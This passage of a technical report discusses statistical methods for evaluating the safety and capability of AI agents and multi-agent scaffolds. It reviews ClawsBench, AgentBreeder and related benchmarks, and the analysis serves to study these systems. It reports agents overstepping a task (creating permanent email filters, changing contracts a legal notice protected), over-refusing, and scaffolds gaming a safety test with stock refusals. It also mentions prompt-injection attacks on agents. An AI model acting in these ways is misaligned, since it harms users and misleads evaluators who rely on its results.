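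In the worked example, the 90% interval for the fall is 3.2 ± 1.645 × 1.59, or 0.6 to 5.8 points. With a margin of 2 points, the test shows neither equivalence nor a fall of more than 2 points, because the interval includes values both above and below 2.

Significance and equivalence are tested separately, so a comparison can show either, both or neither. The table gives changes in the safe rate, and negative values are falls. All rows except the last are from Gringras, who also used a margin of 2 points.

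| Comparison with direct calls | 90% interval (pp) | Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop, four benchmarks combined | −1.19 to −0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct loop, BBQ | −0.72 to +0.31 | No | Yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | −1.54 to +2.07 | No | No |
| Worked example | −5.8 to −0.6 | Yes | No |

The combined ReAct result is a real fall, but too small to matter by Gringras's standard. For map-reduce on sycophancy, the estimated change is close to zero (+0.24), but the interval extends just past the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

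Two systems can be equivalent on average across several benchmarks without being equivalent on each one. The critic pipeline also passes the equivalence test on the four benchmarks combined, where its loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA largely offset each other. When each benchmark is tested separately, the pipeline passes only on the refusal items.

An imperfect judge model shrinks the measured difference, which makes equivalence too easy to show. If the judge has a Youden's J of 0.8 and the same error rates on both systems, the evaluator needs a margin of 1.6 points on the judge's scale to keep a true margin of 2 points.

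### Choosing a margin

Papers rarely declare an equivalence margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found no numerical margin declared beforehand for any of them. Choosing a margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because some margin is always wide enough for the systems to pass. The worked example would pass with any margin above 5.8 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a margin found this way as an exclusion bound. Here, the bound supports saying that the data rule out a fall of more than 5.8 points, but not that the systems are equivalent.

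The reasons researchers give for their margins vary in quality. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and noted that it is smaller than the gaps between models on every benchmark. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, mainly because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with 3 and 7. Comparing a margin with the gaps between models may help someone choose a model, but it is little help in judging harm. If all the models on the market were dangerous, but to very different degrees, a large increase in danger would look small compared with the gaps between them.

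For safety, the margin should depend on the consequences of a failure. If a system handles 10,000 relevant requests a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 200 more unsafe episodes every day. That may be tolerable if "unsafe" means agreeing too readily with a user's opinion, but not if it means sending a customer's records to a stranger. A deployer who would accept at most one extra leak per 10,000 requests needs a margin of 0.01 points. The margin should also reflect the starting rate, because two extra points raise an unsafe rate of 10% by a fifth but multiply a rate of 0.1% by 21.

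Margins this small are often impractical to test. If both systems have an unsafe rate of 0.1% and the margin is 0.1 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 12,000 items for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger fall. For rare and severe harms, it may be more useful to set a ceiling on the multi-agent system's own unsafe rate and to examine every item on which only that system failed. In the worked example, the net loss of 16 is the difference between 40 new failures and 24 improvements. If the new failures include a leak of medical records, improvements on milder items do not compensate for it. Such changes can occur even when the scores are identical. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right.

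Small losses can also add up. Five updates that each lower the safe rate by 1.5 points could all pass a test with a 2-point margin, yet together they lower it by 7.5 points. Comparing each new version with the original system, as well as with the previous version, would reveal the decline.

### How many items the comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. For an unpaired comparison with a 5% two-sided significance level, the number of items per system is

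n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected safe rates and δ is the difference between them. The 1.96 controls false alarms, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 items per system.

For a paired comparison, the term in square brackets becomes d − δ², where d is the share of items on which the systems disagree. If d is 12.8%, as in the worked example, detecting the same fall takes about 390 items. Pairing no longer reduces the number of items needed if d is 22%, the rate of disagreement expected if the systems failed independently.

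To plan an equivalence test, Singh assumes that the true difference is zero and uses

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / margin²

With a 2-point margin and 12.8% disagreement, this gives about 1,980 items. The formula provides 80% power for only one of the two tests, such as ruling out a fall, although Singh describes it as providing 80% power for TOST. The chance of passing both is 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises that chance to 80% and the requirement to about 2,740 items. The table uses these formulas for three rates of disagreement.

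| Share of items with disagreement | Detect a 5-point fall | Detect a 2-point fall | Rule out a fall of 2 points or more | Show equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 240 | 1,560 | 1,240 | 1,710 |
| 12.8% | 390 | 2,500 | 1,980 | 2,740 |
| 20% | 620 | 3,920 | 3,090 | 4,280 |

Ruling out a fall is usually enough for a safety claim, because an improvement is not a safety concern. The last two columns assume that the systems are equally safe. If the multi-agent system is really 1 point less safe, the true difference is only 1 point from the margin, so ruling out a 2-point fall with 12.8% disagreement takes about 7,900 items instead of 1,980.

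The worked example is underpowered. If the true fall is 3.2 points, another test with 500 new items would find a significant difference only about half the time, and 80% power would require about 970 items. Gringras, ignoring the benefit of pairing, calculated that 500 items for one model on one benchmark could reliably detect only falls of about 5.8 points or more from a 90% baseline. A non-significant result from such a test is therefore weak evidence against a fall smaller than that.

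The evaluator has to estimate d before the main test, for example from a 100-item pilot. A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to d. In Singh's data, compressed models disagreed with their originals on 4.8% of items in GPQA, a hard science test, and 14.0% of items in the easier MMLU, so a 2-point margin needs about 750 items on GPQA and about 2,160 on MMLU.

Items on which the systems always agree add nothing to the McNemar test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items whose results are unlikely to change. They cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the items whose results did change. Removing such items is riskier in a safety test of a new scaffold, because a request that a single model always refuses may get through once the scaffold splits it into harmless-looking parts.

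Adding easy items has the opposite effect on equivalence tests. Suppose someone adds 1,000 items to the worked example, and both systems are always safe on these new items. The McNemar result stays the same, with 40 items lost and 24 gained, but the fall shrinks to 1.1 points and its 90% interval becomes 0.2 to 1.9. The multi-agent system now passes the 2-point test without becoming any safer, so the evaluator has to fix both the items and the margin in advance.

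## Pairing safety with capability

A safety score doesn't show whether a system avoided harm through good judgement or failed to act. A system that refuses every request or crashes at its first step does nothing harmful. Evaluators should therefore report safety alongside a capability score from the same configuration.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026) tests agents on simulated email, calendar, chat, document and file-storage services. Without instructions for using these services, Claude Opus 4.6 took no unsafe action in any safety trial, but it also completed none of the ordinary tasks. With instructions, it completed 63% of the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 23% of the safety trials, even though the instructions included five safety rules. Reporting the 63% completion rate alongside the 0% unsafe-action rate would describe an agent that is both capable and harmless,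 which neither condition produced.

### How inability and refusal pass for safety

AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of each task an agent completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a failed attempt at a harmful task therefore counts as safe. Among the 18 models with valid results on AgentHarm and two other benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89 out of 1). It is a small model that gets about 30% on the science test GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and its AgentHarm score can't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

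The difference matters because inability may be temporary. On WASP, a test of web agents, attackers partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often unable to finish the attacker's task. Li and colleagues, in their catalogue of agent safety benchmarks, quote the WASP paper's term for this, "security by incompetence". A better model or scaffold could remove that protection even if the agent became no more willing to follow the attacker.

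One remedy is to record why a model did not act. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or disallowed. A reply that says only that the model has no email tool counts as a non-refusal. AgentHarm would score that reply as safe, so the two benchmarks can give opposite results for the same behavior.

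The scoring formula can also reward a system that makes no judgements at all. R-Judge asks a model to read records of agents' actions and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program's F1 is 0.690, which Wang and colleagues found is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models they scored. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5.

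Evaluators can catch such problems by first scoring trivial systems that always refuse, always comply or do nothing. Three quarters of Gringras's items from XSTest and OR-Bench are harmless, so a system that always refuses scores only 25% on them. One that always complies scores 75%, slightly more than the 74.5% that real models averaged with direct calls. The combined rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a report should separately give the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered.

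### Three ways to pair the scores

An evaluator can run separate safety and capability benchmarks, add a test of over-refusal, or use tasks that score success and safety together. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 12 report usefulness as a separate score, three combine it with safety in one score, and one tests over-refusal. The other 24 do none of these, so an evaluator who uses them has to find a separate capability or over-refusal test.

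| Pairing | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate benchmarks | A general loss of ability | Refusals on tasks that the capability benchmark does not contain |
| Over-refusal test | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Failure to carry out a task after agreeing to it |
| Tasks scored for both | Whether the system can do a job without breaking a rule | The reason for a failure, unless the report separates the outcomes |

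**Separate benchmarks** are the easiest option because the evaluator can use existing tests and compare the results with published ones. But the safety and capability scores then come from different tasks. A system can answer multiple-choice science questions normally and still refuse most open questions, as happened in the AgentBreeder experiment described below. The capability test should therefore resemble the system's real work. A knowledge test only roughly predicts an agent's ability to act. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between a combined MMLU and GPQA score and success on customer-service tasks.

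**Over-refusal tests** use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program. The main tests are XSTest, OKTest, PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that these tests mostly assess each prompt on its own, so they measure how often a model refuses but not whether a small change in wording would reverse its decision.

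Studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found a strong trade-off between benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and those that reward answering harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 models. A trade-off would make that correlation clearly negative. With 21 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41 (this report's calculation), so the second study is evidence against a strong trade-off among its models but not against a moderate one. One of the 21 models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, so frequent refusal doesn't guarantee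 safety, and neither rate can substitute for the other.

An agent is sometimes right to refuse an ordinary-looking request, for example when a payment needs an approval that nobody has given. The judge model in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents with tools, therefore chooses between over-refusal, justified refusal and no refusal. Labels can also count partly helpful responses as refusals. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a search agent that refused fewer than 15% of a sample of OR-Bench prompts, but some of those "refusals" declined one part of a request and offered a useful alternative. A version of the agent trained without a reward for helpfulness refused more than twice as often, which suggests that its developers needed the over-refusal test to see how safety training had made the agent less helpful.

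**Tasks scored for both safety and capability** avoid the mismatch between benchmarks. AgentDojo scores an agent on its legitimate job and on its resistance to hidden instructions. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o's success on the legitimate jobs fell from 69% to 50% under attack, a drop that a count of successful attacks would leave out. ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web agents, counts a task as completed only if the agent also broke no policy. On average, this rate was less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

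A system can't do well on such a combined rate by refusing everything or by ignoring the rules. The safe success rate recommended by Dantas and colleagues uses the same idea. But the combined rate alone counts a harmless failure and a data leak as equally bad. Sorting every episode into safe completion, unsafe action or neither, and reporting all three shares, is more useful.

### What ClawsBench found

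ClawsBench makes that three-way split possible. It has 20 ordinary tasks, such as updating a rota from several calendars, and 24 safety tasks that tempt the agent to, for example, forward confidential figures or obey instructions hidden in a document. Code compares the databases before and after each run, so no judge model is needed. Each safety task is scored from −1 to 1. An irreversible harmful action makes the score negative, doing nothing scores 0, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as safe completion.

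The table gives results for six models run in one scaffold, OpenClaw, with instructions for the services and a prompt containing safety rules. Each model attempted each task five times. The brackets contain 95% bootstrap intervals, which Li, Choe and colleagues computed by resampling whole tasks. The last column is a difference calculated for this report.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety trials: unsafe action | Safety trials: safe completion | Safety trials: neither |
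|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% [42, 82] | 23% [8, 40] | 50% [32, 68] | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 60% [41, 78] | 23% [10, 38] | 48% [32, 63] | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% [38, 77] | 10% [3, 19] | 48% [30, 65] | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% [36, 75] | 13% [3, 27] | 48% [32, 64] | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% [34, 72] | 7% [0, 15] | 41% [27, 55] | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% [21, 57] | 23% [11, 35] | 26% [12, 41] | 51% |

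Opus completed more of the ordinary tasks than any other model, but it also tied with GLM-5 and Flash-Lite for the highest rate of unsafe actions. The confidence intervals are wide because there were so few tasks, and no difference between two models remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The data therefore do not establish that Opus is less safe than GPT-5.4, but they give a buyer no reason to assume that the most capable model is the safest.

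Opus and Flash-Lite have the same unsafe rate, but Opus safely completed almost twice as many safety trials. Flash-Lite more often neither completed the task safely nor acted unsafely, so making it more capable could raise its safe completions, its unsafe actions or both. GPT-5.4 has the lowest unsafe rate and the largest share of trials with neither outcome, partly because it over-refuses. In the OpenClaw scaffold, it refused 39 runs after reading a warning from the simulated services that "Authentication is disabled", but in the Codex scaffold it continued after reading the same warning.

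Some of the harm came from doing too much. When asked to do a one-time clean-up of an inbox, Opus created more than 23 permanent email filters. Sonnet, in the Claude Code scaffold, found a legal notice that forbade changes to some contracts, misclassified it as the kind of malicious instruction its safety rules required it to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

Giving agents better instructions for the services made them more useful but also more dangerous, and an evaluator who measured only task success would have missed the added danger. In the Gemini CLI scaffold, Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of safety trials when it had only the service instructions, and in 33% when it also had the prompt with safety rules.

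The 63% success rate and the 23% unsafe rate come from different tasks, so they are not shares of the same trials. The researchers had also refined the prompt on a pilot that used most of the same tasks, which probably inflated the success rates. Each run used a single agent, so the benchmark can provide a method for a multi-agent evaluation but not the numbers to expect from one.

### Safety scores that track capability

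Pairing a safety score with a capability score is less informative if both measure the same thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum, used as each model's capability score, captured 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher is safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

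| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer stated in the passage | Reading past a stereotype | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, answer left open | Not guessing from a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's opinion | −0.67 |
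| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA is nearly a capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to general capability, and recommend that developers of new ones publish the correlation with capability.

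A high correlation means that a better score may only show that the model is more capable. The benchmark can still be useful, because false answers can do harm whatever their cause. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would have a low correlation too.

The table shows another reason to report Gringras's four benchmarks separately. More capable models tend to score better on some and worse on others, so an average over the four can stay flat while a model's abilities and conduct both change.

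Later studies confirm that the link depends on the benchmark. Desai and colleagues compared model rankings on 48 benchmarks and found that rankings for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation with capability was strongly negative. Rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled those on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model. Over-refusal on OR-Bench was clearly distinct from capability. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

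The correlation between safety and capability also depends on the metric. For the same R-Judge answers, Wang and colleagues found a correlation with MMLU of 0.71 for balanced accuracy but 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. Their study also shows that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. Across the first seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

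Two more studies found little connection between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools when given the chance, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation fell to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average of each model and each language, so general differences between models and between languages accounted for nearly all of it.

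All these correlations compare different models, or one model in different languages, so they don't predict what happens when a developer puts one model into a new scaffold. Even when the model stays the same, a scaffold can raise or lower capability, so the evaluator has to measure both safety and capability before and after the change. If adding a critic raises TruthfulQA and MMLU scores by similar amounts, a general improvement in answering is enough to explain the TruthfulQA gain. The case for a real safety gain is much stronger if the critic raises resistance to jailbreaks while capability and over-refusal stay level.

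### AgentBreeder: searching for scaffolds that are safe and capable

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, used paired scores to design multi-agent scaffolds automatically. Their program begins with seven scaffolds written by people. In one, called Debate, several agents argue about the answer. In another, Step-Back Abstraction, the model first considers the general principle behind a question. The scaffolds all run on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes new scaffolds as Python code. Each generation of the search has four steps:

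1. The program scores the newest scaffolds on one capability benchmark and on SaladData, a set of harmful questions from SALAD-Bench disguised by various attack methods. A judge model decides whether each reply is safe, using yes-or-no questions derived from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.
2. It groups all the scaffolds so far by the similarity of their names and code, so that one successful design does not crowd out the rest.
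3. Within each group, it keeps the scaffolds on the Pareto front.
4. Claude rewrites one of these scaffolds, or combines two of them, to produce ten new ones. The possible rewrites include adding an agent that oversees ethics, or a fail-safe that returns a standard reply when it detects harm.

A scaffold is on the Pareto front if no other scaffold beats it on one score without losing on the other. Of the seven starting scaffolds, only Quality-Diversity and Step-Back Abstraction are on the front. Quality-Diversity scored 78.0 on the reading test DROP and 25.8% on safety, while Step-Back Abstraction scored 71.4 and 40.8%. Each of the other five scored lower than one of these two on both measures.

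Reporting the front does not require deciding how many points of capability a point of safety is worth, so it is a good way to present results to readers with different priorities. However, the front does not rank the systems on it, and it can include useless ones. A system that refused everything would stay on the front unless another system was equally safe and more capable.

Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations with each of three capability benchmarks: DROP, GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU. They then tested the best scaffolds on 250 new items per benchmark, with 95% bootstrap confidence intervals. They also added TruthfulQA as a measure of helpfulness, whereas Gringras used it as a measure of safety. The table gives the main results with their interval margins.

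| Scaffold | Capability | Safety (SaladData) | Helpfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Back Abstraction, the safest starting scaffold | DROP 71.4 ± 4.3, MMLU 79.2 ± 4.8, GPQA 30.8 ± 5.2 | 40.8 ± 5.6 | 85.2 ± 4.4 |
| DROP search: most capable | DROP 79.0 ± 3.8 | 46.4 ± 6.4 | 88.0 ± 4.0 |
| DROP search: safest, and best on all scores | DROP 62.0 ± 4.8 | 86.0 ± 4.0 | 83.6 ± 4.4 |
| MMLU search: most capable | MMLU 85.2 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.6 | 81.2 ± 4.4 |
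| MMLU search: safest, and best on all scores | MMLU 84.0 ± 4.4 | 84.4 ± 4.0 | 76.0 ± 5.2 |
| GPQA search: most capable | GPQA 39.2 ± 5.6 | 52.0 ± 6.8 | 57.6 ± 6.4 |
| GPQA search: safest | GPQA 31.2 ± 6.0 | 95.2 ± 2.4 | 49.6 ± 6.4 |
| GPQA search: best on all scores | GPQA 36.8 ± 5.2 | 49.2 ± 6.8 | 86.8 ± 4.0 |

The safest scaffold from the GPQA search scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on helpfulness, while every starting scaffold had scored at least 85% on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds were gaming the safety test by giving a stock refusal to any question outside their domain. Only the helpfulness benchmark exposed the problem, since the scaffold's GPQA score of 31.2% was within the starting scaffolds' range of 28.4% to 32.4%.

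Rosser and Foerster excluded scaffolds that gamed the test before choosing the best one, but their paper gives no numerical rule for the exclusion. The exclusion mattered because choosing by the sum of the three scores would have selected the 95.2% scaffold, which refuses. By this report's calculation, its scores add up to 176.0, compared with 172.8 for the scaffold they chose. Setting a minimum helpfulness score before the search would remove the need for such a judgement afterwards.

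### Checking AgentBreeder's headline results

The paper's abstract reports a 79.4% average rise in safety "while maintaining or improving capability scores", but its tables support a more modest claim. The differences and margins below are this report's calculations unless attributed to Rosser and Foerster. They treat the systems as unpaired because the paper gives only totals, not results for each item.

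The 79.4% is an average relative increase over Step-Back Abstraction, the safest starting scaffold, which was 40.8% safe. The three chosen scaffolds were 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2% safe, which are relative gains of 111%, 107% and 21%. In percentage points the gains are 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4, an average of 32.4. This baseline was a cautious choice, since any other starting scaffold would have made the rise look larger. But the three searches had very different results, which the average doesn't show. The next table compares each chosen scaffold with Step-Back Abstraction on all three scores, in percentage points.

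| Chosen scaffold | Safety | Capability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP search | +45.2 ± 6.9 | −9.4 ± 6.4 | −1.6 ± 6.2 |
| MMLU search | +43.6 ± 6.9 | +4.8 ± 6.5 | −9.2 ± 6.8 |
| GPQA search | +8.4 ± 8.8 | +6.0 ± 7.4 | +1.6 ± 5.9 |

The first two searches produced large gains in safety that chance can't explain, but the DROP scaffold became worse at reading and the MMLU scaffold became less helpful. The third search showed no clear loss elsewhere, but its gain in safety could be due to chance.

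The loss on DROP is larger against the most capable starting scaffold, which scored 78.0. The chosen scaffold scored 62.0, which is 16.0 points lower, with a margin of 6.2. The result is compatible with unchanged capability only against weaker baselines, such as a single agent that reasons step by step (66.6).

Rosser and Foerster also report that capability rose by as much as 21.0% on GPQA. This is a relative increase, from the best starting score of 32.4% to 39.2%, or 6.8 points with a margin of 8.2. The scaffold that scored 39.2% had a helpfulness of only 57.6% and was not the one they chose based on all scores. The chosen scaffold scored 36.8% on GPQA, a gain of 4.4 points with a margin of 7.9. The search did not find a system with both the best safety gain and the best capability gain.

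The most encouraging result, which is not in the headline, is that the most capable scaffold from the DROP search scored higher than all seven starting scaffolds on DROP, safety and helpfulness. It was 20.6 points safer (margin 8.6) than Quality-Diversity, the starting scaffold with the highest DROP score, and scored nearly the same on DROP. But it was only 5.6 points safer than Step-Back Abstraction, which is within the margin of 8.5. It was also selected as the best of about 200 candidates, which tends to exaggerate results.

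In a second mode, the program searched for scaffolds that were capable but unsafe, to imitate a designer who rewards the wrong thing by mistake. After ten generations with DROP, its most harmful scaffold gave unsafe replies to 81.6% of the questions, compared with 76.8% for the most harmful starting scaffold. Rosser and Foerster infer that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's safety than to strengthen it. The difference of 4.8 points has a margin of error of 6.8, so it only weakly supports this inference. In the same run, the scaffold with the highest DROP score (75.0) gave unsafe replies to only 26.0% of the questions, a lower rate than any starting scaffold. The paper reports no helpfulness score for it, so frequent refusals could explain the low rate.

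The two modes started from the same seven scaffolds and used the same safety questions, so their results can be checked against each other. If every reply is either safe or unsafe, the safe rate in one table should be close to 100% minus the unsafe rate in the other.

| Starting scaffold | Safe rate, main table | Safe rate implied by the second mode | Difference (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | 29.2% | 23.2% | −6.0 |
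| Self-Consistency | 22.8% | 29.2% | +6.4 |
| Self-Refinement | 26.0% | 28.4% | +2.4 |
| Debate | 36.4% | 44.0% | +7.6 |
| Step-Back Abstraction | 40.8% | 42.0% | +1.2 |
| Quality-Diversity | 25.8% | 26.4% | +0.6 |
| Role Assignment | 18.0% | 53.6% | +35.6 |

Six of the seven differences are within their margins of 7 to 9 points. The exception is Role Assignment, which gives the model an expert role suited to the question. It is the least safe starting scaffold in one table and the safest in the other. The paper does not mention this discrepancy.

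The discrepancy affects the headline result. If 53.6% were the right figure, Role Assignment would replace Step-Back Abstraction as the baseline, the three gains would be 32.4, 30.8 and −4.4 points, and the average relative rise would be 37% instead of 79%. Rosser and Foerster have published their code, so someone could rerun this scaffold on the 250 safety items to settle which figure is correct.

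## Reporting results across several benchmarks

A table with more intervals is more likely to have at least one that misses its true value. If the errors are independent, five 95% intervals are all correct in 77% of studies (0.95⁵), and 20 intervals are all correct in 36%. Errors may be correlated when rows share items or episodes, which changes these figures. But if each of the five intervals has 95% coverage, the chance that all are correct is still at least 75%, because the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the five 5% error rates.

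An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in a whole table of five rows can use the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the rows and so gives each a 99% interval. For a system with 434 safe answers to 500 questions, the Wilson interval widens from 83.6%–89.5% to 82.4%–90.2%. The wider intervals suit readers who will pick out rows after seeing the results. A bank that decided beforehand to look only at data leaks can use the ordinary 95% interval for that row.

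### Correcting a set of comparisons

Significance tests have the same problem. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The table applies the two usual p-value corrections to invented comparisons between a team of agents and the single model it runs on.

| Comparison | p-value | Holm-adjusted | Benjamini–Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
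| Office tasks completed | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Hidden instructions resisted | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.046 |
| Bias questions answered correctly | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.046 |

**Holm's method** sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, so the last value rises from 0.046 to 0.082. The method keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

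**The Benjamini–Hochberg method** multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by m/i, so the multipliers here are 4, 2, 4/3 and 1. An adjusted value can't be higher than the one after it, so the third drops from 0.055 to 0.046. This method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among significant results. Its 5% guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

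Two of the four differences are significant under Holm and all four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm suits a few planned comparisons where acting on one false positive would have serious consequences, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a large exploratory grid, where the aim is to find results worth following up and a few false positives are acceptable. Gringras used Holm for the three planned comparisons between scaffolds and direct calls, and Benjamini–Hochberg for the grid of models, benchmarks and scaffolds. That grid has 69 cells with data, so uncorrected tests would produce three or four false positives even if no scaffold had any effect.

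Both corrections make it harder to declare a difference, which is cautious when testing for an improvement but not when testing whether a system has become less safe. A developer could hide a loss of safety by adding irrelevant benchmarks. For example, adding a fifth comparison that shows no effect raises the Holm-adjusted p-value for harmless requests from 0.045 to 0.060, so the difference is no longer significant. Evaluators should therefore fix the set of comparisons in advance, report the uncorrected p-values as well, and treat an uncorrected sign of harm as a reason to collect more data.

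No correction for multiple testing is necessary when a system must pass a separate safety test on every benchmark before release. If the system is unsafe on one benchmark, it can be released only by wrongly passing that test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But this rule often rejects safe systems. If each of five independent tests has 80% power, a system that is safe on all five benchmarks passes every test only 33% of the time.

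### How many leaderboard gaps survive

Chandrahas took a published comparison of nine models on the knowledge test MMLU and applied Holm's correction across all 36 pairs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, the five of 1.5 percentage points or more were significant, while the other three (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not.

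The result depends on the correction. The unpaired formula gives the three gaps uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all eight gaps would be significant without a correction or under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is a reasonable choice for a ranking, since a ranking is correct only if every place is right. The number of pairs made little difference, because Holm multiplies the three largest p-values by at most 3 whether the set contains all 36 pairs or only the eight neighbouring ones.

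Chandrahas had only the total scores and so could not run a paired test, which would probably have been more sensitive. Three is therefore best read as an upper bound. Chandrahas also used the published scores as given, although it is unclear from the source whether one laboratory ran all nine models the same way.

Safety rankings usually rest on much less data than MMLU rankings. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and a benchmark with 500 has a standard error about 5.3 times as large at the same score. A 7-point gap on the smaller benchmark is therefore about as convincing as a 1.3-point gap on MMLU. Most of the gaps on the MMLU leaderboard would be too small to detect on a safety benchmark of that size.

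### Why the best of many systems looks too good

A developer who tests many systems and reports the best one will usually overstate its safety. Suppose 200 agent teams all have a true safe rate of 40%, and each is tested on 100 items. The standard error of each team's score is 4.9 points. The highest of 200 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring team should score between 53% and 54%. In more than 99% of such searches, that team's 95% Wilson interval would lie entirely above the true rate of 40%.

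The exaggeration is smaller with fewer candidates or more items. The best of five such teams would score about 46% on 100 items, and the best of 200 would score about 44% on 1,000 items. One remedy is to widen the winner's interval to allow for 200 comparisons, which would make the margin about 18 points. A better one is to test the winner once on fresh items, as the AgentBreeder search did. On 100 new items, the winner's expected score is 40% and its margin about 10 points.

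Choosing among prompts, temperatures or versions of a critic causes the same bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning and reporting on the same items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in work to bring out a model's abilities. Its guide recommends three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items matters more. If an evaluator keeps 25% of a 500-item benchmark for the final score, the margin of error at a safe rate of 90% is 5.3 points, versus 2.6 for the full set. An evaluator who has little to tune should keep a larger share for the final score.

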